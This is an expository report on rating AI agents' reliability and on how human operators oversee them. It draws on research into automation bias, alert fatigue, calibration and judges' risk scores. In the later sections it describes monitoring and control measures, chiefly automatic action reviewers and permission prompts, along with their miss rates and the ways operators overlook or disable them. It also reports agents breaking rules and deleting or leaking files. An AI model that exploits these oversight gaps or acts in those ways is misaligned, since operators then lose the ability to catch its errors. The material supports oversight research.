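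In 2010, the United Nations changed how its Human Development Index combines health, education and income, replacing a simple average with the geometric mean. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the aim was to stop treating the three as perfect substitutes. Critics objected that the new formula made Africa look much worse than it should. The index's head of research replied, in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its results. The same advice applies to companies choosing a formula to score their own agents, because they may be tempted to pick the one that makes those agents look best.

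The OECD considers both the average and the geometric mean unsuitable when no amount of strength elsewhere should make up for a weakness. Using the lowest value as the grade avoids this problem, but it ignores every other dimension. Q and S both score 0.35, although S is bad at everything. The operator also cannot tell whether the weak dimension is safety or something less urgent, such as speed. If the measurements are noisy, an agent measured on more dimensions is more likely to get a low score by chance.

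A separate minimum for the few dimensions that matter most is probably better than any of these formulas alone. NEWS2's rule for single extreme readings works similarly, and Hood's advice that weak provenance or attestation should dominate the total has the same purpose. But the operator then receives more than one grade.

### Twelve measurements of reliability

The clearest evidence that agents differ in ways an average conceals comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They argue that the usual measure of an agent, the share of tasks it completes, leaves out most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They propose twelve measurements in four dimensions:

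| Dimension | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and need similar time and money |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident about tasks it gets right (discrimination), and a combined measure called the Brier score |
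| Safety | How often the agent stays within its rules, and how severe its violations are |

Agents with the same success rate can differ in how consistent they are. The formula for consistent outcomes takes an agent's success rate on each task, doubles it, subtracts 1 and squares the result. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest gets a perfect 1. An agent that succeeds on three of five attempts at every task gets 0.04. Both succeed 60 per cent of the time, but an operator could safely use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do.

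Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They took 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 per cent. Agents rated their own confidence after each task, and another language model judged whether they had broken any rules.

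Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The individual measurements moved in different directions:

- Outcomes remained inconsistent, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar actions each time but to take them in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
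- Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers only reworded the request.
- Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and in some of the newest models got worse.
- Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

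A single reliability score would have hidden these differences. An operator might check repeated tasks if an agent is inconsistent, and give it standard instructions if it is sensitive to wording.

Rabanser and colleagues publish an overall score, the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out and treat it as a separate, hard constraint because the most important safety failures are rare. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would still have an excellent average score. They also advise people to look at the individual measurements that matter for their own use.

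Even their separate safety score can hide tail risk. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, and subtract the result from 1. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits the worst kind of violation in 1 per cent of tasks or the mildest kind in 4 per cent. If P's failures counted as the mildest kind and Q's as the worst, P would score 0.995 and Q 0.999, so Q would appear safer. On this scale the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, but Q's failures cost 400 times as much as P's. The researchers also report frequency and severity separately, which would reveal the difference.

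The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and the model that judged safety can make mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that other people might reasonably choose different measurements. The most important limit is that no operators took part, so the results show that profiles contain extra information, but not that it helps people supervise agents better.

### The agent's record and the next action

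A profile gives more detail than a grade, but both describe an agent's behaviour over many cases, not the specific payment awaiting approval.

Suppose P makes 1,000 payments and 20 fail, its usual rate of 2 per cent. P had to guess which account the user meant in 50 cases, and 15 of those payments failed, compared with 5 of the other 950. If each failure loses 50 dollars, a guessed payment loses 15 dollars on average, so it should get a 5-dollar review. The others lose about 26 cents on average, so they should not. Reviewing only the guessed payments cuts the average cost per payment from 1 dollar to 50 cents, but the operator could not identify those 50 from P's grade or its profile.

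An agent's own confidence in each action can help people decide what to check only if it tends to be higher when the agent is right. Rabanser and colleagues describe an imaginary agent that reviews code and is about 70 per cent confident in every bug it reports. If 70 per cent of the bugs are real, the agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which reports to check. Their results on GAIA suggest that real agents have a similar weakness. Recent models judge their average success more accurately than older ones did but are no better at spotting the individual tasks they will fail. This ability has improved on τ-bench, but most models' confidence there was still no better than chance for identifying the tasks they had done correctly.

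Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that an agent should pause because of something missing from the specific operation it is about to carry out, not because of a general lack of confidence. They identify three such gaps:

- The agent lacks information that the operation requires. If a user says "give Sarah a bonus", the agent may not know which Sarah, how much or why.
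- The agent cannot confirm the current state of affairs, such as whether its previous action worked.
- The action makes a binding commitment or a major change that nobody has explicitly approved.

An operator could check for the same gaps before approving an action. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, software that enforced these checks blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions. It scored 75 to 92 per cent for usability on authorised scenarios, so the checks also hindered some legitimate work. The test did not measure whether operators make better decisions when they see the checks' results.

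An agent's average score may also be a poor measure of whether it pauses when it should. Citing earlier work, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that current graders of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card. Someone who approves payments would much prefer the first agent, but the two would have the same success rate.

The average is still useful as a starting point. Suppose a warning sign, such as a guessed account number, is 20 times as common among failed actions as among successful ones. If the agent fails on average once in 100 actions, an action with the warning sign has about a 17 per cent chance of failing. If it fails once in 1,000, the chance is about 2 per cent. This works only if the record comes from similar actions, so an average based mostly on calendar entries is a poor starting point for judging a bank transfer.

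## Do people check less when a score looks good?

An operator with good evidence that an agent rarely fails should check it less often. Suppose a review costs 5 dollars. If each of agent P's failures costs 50 dollars, skipping reviews makes sense as long as fewer than one action in ten fails. If each of agent Q's failures costs 20,000 dollars, it makes sense only if fewer than one action in 4,000 fails. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, suggests that showing this takes a number of error-free audits, on cases of the same kind, equal to 3 divided by the acceptable failure rate. That is 30 audits for P and 12,000 for Q. The 50 actions behind AWS's trust score could at best justify skipping reviews like P's.

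A good score does harm when it leads an operator to check less than the evidence warrants. *Counting the Bandages* shows mathematically that a reviewer who overrates a draft's author checks less and lets more errors through. In a test with a language model as the reviewer, the model let more errors through only because it checked less. At any given level of effort, it accepted no more bad work than before. Its prompt stated the cost of checking, though, so the test shows little about tired or hurried people.

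### Pilots and students with automated aids

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people flying a simulator made more mistakes when a computer monitored the aircraft's systems and advised them what to do. According to Aviation Today (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers flew with the computer, and half relied on their gauges. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were 100 per cent reliable, and warned the group with the computer that it was highly reliable but not infallible.

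Students with the computer missed about 41 per cent of the events that the gauges showed but the computer failed to flag, compared with 3 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. The gauges-only group received no false recommendations, so there is no direct comparison for the 65 per cent figure.

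Like the silent computer, a good grade could give an operator a reason to assume that nothing needs attention. The experiment is only indirect evidence of this. It measured the effect of having an aid, but everyone in the computer group heard the same description of its reliability, so it doesn't show whether a better rating would have made the students check even less. It does suggest that a general warning offers weak protection, because the students often did not use information that was in front of them and that they knew was perfect.

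Experienced professionals have the same problem. Aviation Today also describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They may have wanted to save effort, or deferred to a machine that seemed more reliable than they were. Pilots who haven't been following events closely may also doubt their own reading of the instruments. An operator who joins an agent's run halfway through is in a similar position.

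In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, that both experts and novices make these errors, and that training and instructions do not prevent them. Training helped slightly in another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. People who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong recommendations, but they missed just as many events that the computer did not flag. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone, so adding a second approver may not help much if both see the same reassuring grade.

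Studies with newer AI tools differ on how large the effect is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. The other four all tested experts on realistic work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of the bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

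In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent. They made 560 assessments with an AI's advice. In 38 of these, or 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 7 per cent understates how often wrong advice misleads experts, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not change how often the experts gave way to wrong advice, but when they did, their estimates were further off under time pressure.

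### Showing the AI's accuracy or confidence

Unlike the flight experiment, *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) varied what people were told about the aid's reliability. People who were confident in their own judgement accepted 30 per cent of its recommendations when told it was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 16 per cent when told it was less accurate. Less confident people accepted more recommendations, and the stated accuracy made no significant difference to them. A better score can therefore make some people defer more, though it may have the least influence on those who already doubt themselves.

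People can also rely too little on an AI with a good score. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. They answered 37 per cent of the questions correctly on their own and 50 per cent after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI's past accuracy held, accepting every answer would have raised that to about 76 per cent. Explanations of the AI's answers made participants more confident but no more accurate.

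An overall accuracy figure doesn't help people tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether continually updated information about an aid's confidence would help more. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw the updated confidence information.

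Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a fixed trust score with a figure for the current situation, and pilots did better with the current figure. It supports giving operators information about each action when they decide whether to approve or interrupt it, provided the information is reliable.

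Later results are mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a confidence display helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI partners. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and the quality of its explanations changed how much its confidence mattered.

A confidence display can also mislead. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to pick which of three cities a photo showed. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group.

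| Average confidence shown | People who noticed the mismatch | Adoption of the AI's advice | Misuse (adopting wrong advice) | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 40% | | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | | 57% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 70% | 41% | 7.2 points |

Inflating the figure by ten points reduced the benefit people gained from the AI by about 40 per cent. Most of them thought the inflated figure was about right. This is a strong reason to check a trust score's calibration before showing the score to anyone. Hood's current draft would not allow that check.

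In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and showed them during a practice phase whether each answer was correct. About three-quarters now recognised the problem, and they followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, so their overall results did not significantly improve. Putting a warning next to an unreliable grade may have the same effect.

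With enough feedback, people can learn how much to trust a misleading figure. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, along with an AI's judgement of which colour was most common and its confidence in that judgement. Participants judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. After each of 50 trials, participants found out whether they had been correct.

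| The AI's confidence | Correct in trials 1–10 | Correct in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model this learning with a formula that converts displayed confidence into perceived accuracy. Both are expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

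perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × displayed confidence

Here *b* is a person's baseline trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they react to changes in its confidence. After each trial, both values shift in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* averaged 0.69, so a typical participant would believe an answer shown at 60 per cent confidence about 71 per cent of the time. In the overconfident condition, answers shown at that level were almost always wrong, and participants had mostly corrected for this by the last ten trials. Participants found reversed confidence much harder to correct for, and 44 per cent of those who saw it never learned to use it properly.

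Operators would rarely find learning this easy. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, and participants discovered every error immediately. An agent that rarely fails gives its operator few errors to learn from, and a payment to the wrong account may go unnoticed for weeks.

Designers could instead withhold the AI's output when the AI's confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that, among clinicians, this reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which people miss a real problem. These are often the most harmful errors for an operator watching for dangerous actions.

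### Judges and child-welfare staff

Professionals who use risk scores at work behave differently from the students in the flight simulator. Many American courts give judges the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new arrests. A local formula turns its scores into a bail recommendation. Judges may ignore the recommendation, and often do.

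Two trials show how much difference the score makes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 from four counties in Utah. Both trials randomised whether the judge saw the assessment. The percentages below are calculated from the counts and shares in the two papers.

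| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Release when the recommendation was stricter | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

Showing the score changed about six decisions in every hundred in both Dane County and Utah. The Dane County judge tended to be more lenient than the score and the Utah judges were much harsher, but most kept to their own practice. Reviewing the wider research in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) similarly conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

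Judges in Dane County did no obvious harm by deciding independently of the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score made judges' decisions no more accurate, and that following it automatically would have tended to make them worse, with cash bail imposed on more people who would have caused no trouble if released. Such scores are also only moderately good at prediction. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial instruments were tested on pairs of people in which only one went on to reoffend or miss court. The instruments gave that person the higher score in 64 to 73 per cent of pairs.

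The freedom to override can still produce unfair results. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises earlier studies of pretrial scores, including one by Stevenson that found detention fell much less than reformers had hoped. Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky found that the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. A company that lets operators overrule an agent's score should therefore record each override and how the case turns out.

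Imai and colleagues also object that a risk score predicts what will happen if the judge does not intervene, while the judge needs to know whether intervening would change the outcome. Bail might prevent a crime by one defendant, make no difference to another and make a third more likely to reoffend. Likewise, a low trust score may show that an agent is likely to fail, but not whether stopping it halfway through a database migration would help.

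The best field evidence on wrong scores comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be taken into care or reported again. If the predicted risk of being taken into care was high enough, the system labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The fault fed the model incorrect inputs, so some workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with workers' decisions in 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

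The workers did use the score. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they chose more high-risk cases. They investigated 71 per cent of the cases that the correct score would have made mandatory, up from 58 per cent.

Workers also resisted many of the errors, especially when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and around 30 per cent of the rest. When a case should have been mandatory, they were about as likely to investigate it even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. They resisted inflated scores less well, investigating 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault.

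Later investigations suggest the workers were right to suspect the low scores. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Workers heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records directly, so the fault did not affect all the information they had. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The tool showed no inputs or explanation, which may have encouraged them to keep reading the original records. These are interpretations, because nobody ran a controlled comparison. Many of the wrong scores were also only slightly wrong.

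The students in the flight simulator had perfect gauges, so access to other information can't be the whole explanation. But the hotline workers had to handle the call whatever the score, and they were making real decisions about children. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research which found that social accountability reduces automation bias. They also note that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, where people judge what is happening now, and that people tend to distrust algorithms more when the task is to predict what someone will do.

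An operator who approves an agent's payment is judging a present situation, as the pilot does, more than predicting a future one, as the judge does. But the operator may lack the hotline worker's independent view of the case. If the only account of a payment comes from the agent, the operator has little to check a good grade against. And if a threshold lets high-scoring agents act without approval, the operator never sees their actions. The same problem arises when lenders use credit-score cut-offs.

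### A coding agent whose defects passed the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied people supervising a real AI agent. In preliminary interviews, 12 regular users of generative AI said they checked less when a task seemed unimportant, when they were short of time or when the AI had done well before. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only when something went wrong.

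The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. Participants asked a coding agent to write a function and could then read, edit or test the code. They could not finish a task until the code passed a set of automatic checks. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that the checks caught, and one with a silent defect that they did not catch.

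Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Similarly, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's work made people more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

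Most participants did try to check the code. In only six of the 71 tasks did they rely on the automatic checks alone. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Any checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checking a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Producing evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognising the defect from that evidence | 30 |
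| Fixing it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The most common reason they missed defects was that they used generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

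Time spent and programming skill predicted success better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates on individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 per cent, so the overall rate of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

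A pass mark is the same kind of cue as a good grade, because both give the operator a short, favourable summary they can use instead of checking. One participant said that when the tests and the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Relying on the pass mark was more reasonable than relying on a grade would have been, though, because the pass mark came from tests of the code in front of the participant, whereas a trust score summarises an agent's past behaviour. The study had no group that worked without a pass mark, so it can't show how much of the problem the pass mark caused.

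After seeing how their first three solutions turned out, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They checked just as often, but their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. Some of the improvement may reflect practice. When they missed a defect, they were still as confident as before.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed the automatic checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the two groups did not face the same mix of tasks. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive, not conclusive. The study's overall totals also imply one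 more fix after a visible failure than this breakdown contains, and one more fix in the smaller group would double its success rate. If the pattern holds up in larger studies, a drop in an agent's score might make an operator more careful for the next action or two, and one routine success might be enough to undo the effect.

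## Do operators stop responding when there are too many warnings?

Warnings about individual actions could keep an operator from relying too heavily on a good grade, but only if the operator responds to them. People who favour a single grade doubt that operators will. Hospitals have over 20 years of evidence on this from prescribing software, which warns doctors about drug allergies and dangerous drug combinations.

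### Drug alerts in hospitals

A doctor who sees a drug alert can accept it and change the prescription, or override it. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, a 2006 review of 17 papers by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that doctors in one hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 alerts, and cites other recent studies with rates of 91 to 96 per cent.

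Many alerts are trivial, so these rates do not prove that doctors have stopped paying attention. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) studied primary care practices that had screened out most unimportant alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40 per cent of 24,849 alerts. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68 per cent of these overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at greater risk of problems such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

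*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested several explanations for why clinicians override alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of drug alerts, so no cause could lower the rate much further. The results are clearer for 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. A typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders they received.

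| Possible cause | What the researchers measured | Result for reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Too much work | Patients and visits per year | No detectable effect |
| Too many reminders at once | Reminders per visit | Acceptance 30% lower for each extra reminder |
| Uninformative reminders | Share that repeated an earlier reminder to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year | Acceptance 10% lower for each extra five percentage points |
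| Growing used to a reminder | Monthly acceptance of six new reminders | No decline over time |

Extra reminders can lower the acceptance rate so much that clinicians accept fewer reminders in total. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20 per cent of them, an average of 0.60 per visit. If a fourth reminder cut the rate by 30 per cent, to 14 per cent, the clinician would accept only 0.56 per visit.

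Ancker and colleagues could not fully separate repetition from uninformative content. Nobody could read more than a million alerts to judge their value, so they used repeated alerts as a stand-in for uninformative ones. However, clinicians' response to six new reminders did not decline, even though they saw the same reminder repeatedly. This suggests that people tire of being told the same thing about the same patient more than they tire of a familiar kind of warning. But six reminders are not many, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

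Ignoring reminders may also increase their number, because a clinician who ignores one may well see it again at the next visit. The evidence on the number of alerts is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues report that an influential review found no relationship across studies between the volume of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

People who receive alerts care about their relevance and timing. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. One of them wanted an additional alert for when all of a patient's blood tests were back. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mostly negative in 30 of them, and in some cases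 staff deliberately disabled the alarms.

### A threshold is an alarm

A trust score becomes an alarm when someone sets a threshold on it. With a threshold of 0.80, Hood's example agent, which scores 0.78, triggers the alarm with every request, always for the same reason, much like a reminder that repeats for the same patient.

An alarm that judged each action separately would tell the operator more, but it would still be wrong most of the time if harmful actions were rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 95 per cent of harmful actions and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 1.9 per cent. In general:

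share of alarms that are real = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the base rate of harmful actions, *d* is the share of harmful actions that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. In this example, *f* would have to fall from 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be real.

These alarms are still worth having, because a flagged action is 19 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. If a review costs 5 dollars and always catches the harm, reviewing every flagged action saves money as long as a harmful action costs more than about 268 dollars. But the operator will find only one real problem in every 54 alarms, and has to check the other 53 just as carefully.

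The obvious way to reduce warnings is to raise the alarm threshold, but the detector then misses more harmful actions, as the next table shows. The table assumes that the detector gives each action a risk score, and that the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width. The second row shows the detector described above.

| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms per 100,000 actions | Harmful actions missed, of 100 | Alarms that are real |
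|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 5 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 17 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 42 | 37% |

Even if the company accepts missing 42 of the 100 harmful actions, most alarms are false. Only a detector that better distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones can reduce both missed harmful actions and false alarms at once.

AI developers face the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a separate model, instead of the user, approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A fast first stage flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines only the flagged actions, so it can clear false alarms but cannot catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed. With both stages, false alarms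 fall to 0.4 per cent and misses rise to 17 per cent.

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the first stage alone would raise about 8,600 alarms per 100,000 actions, of which 1 per cent would be real. Both stages together would raise about 480, of which 17 per cent would be real. These miss rates are rough because Anthropic measured them on only 52 real cases.

### Alarms with several levels

A yes-or-no alarm gives the same warning for every flagged action, although some are much more suspicious than others. A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how likely a real problem is. NEWS2 is similar, with a stronger response at each higher level.

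The detector in the table could show a red alarm for the riskiest actions, those that meet the threshold in the last row, and an amber alarm for everything else it now flags. Per 100,000 actions, the operator would see 158 red alarms, of which 37 per cent would be real, and 4,932 amber alarms, of which 0.8 per cent would be real. If a review costs 5 dollars, a red alarm is worth checking when the harm would cost more than about 14 dollars, and an amber alarm when it would cost more than about 665 dollars.

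Suppose each harmful action costs $300. An operator with the yes-or-no alarm should review everything it flags, for a net gain of about $3,050. If the operator can see the levels, reviewing only the red alarms is best, and the net gain rises to about $16,600. A yes-or-no alarm with the higher threshold would do just as well here, but a display with several levels would also work for payments, where a mistake might cost $5,000 and the amber cases, which the higher threshold leaves out, are worth reviewing too.

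People seem able to use the levels in likelihood alarms. Sorkin and colleagues (1988) and Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) tested these alarms in laboratory experiments where participants also had a second task. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that the alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants trusted likelihood alarms more than yes-or-no alarms, complied with them more and did better at both tasks. They did best when they could also check an alarm against the underlying data.

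There is less evidence from real workplaces. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes tiered drug alerts as feasible in single-site studies. A letter grade also has several levels, but they rate the agent, while a likelihood alarm for an operator would have to rate the agent's action.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

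Operators of coding agents already receive frequent warnings, because many of these agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems it examined.

Users approve almost all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93 per cent, and later one of 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent. But people reject plans for many ordinary reasons, such as preferring another design, and most commands are harmless. Like the override rates in hospitals, an approval rate of 97 per cent could reflect good judgement, inattention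 or both.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. An automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

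Alert fatigue predicts this, but it can't explain most of the failure, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. If they had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have refused only about 17 per cent overall, up from 13.6. The testers also had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, since they were not working on their own code. Anthropic ran the study to support making automatic review the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

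Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Almost half of its command-line users have written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything. According to The Decoder, experienced users let the agent run without approvals more often than new users do. Their reason could be justified trust as well as fatigue.

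*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or of flaws that would allow it. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without approval. In 31, the user got a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it approves whatever code the script contains.

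More than twice as many reports involved missing prompts as uninformative ones. These counts don't show that missing prompts are more dangerous, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended without trouble. The two causes are also connected. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

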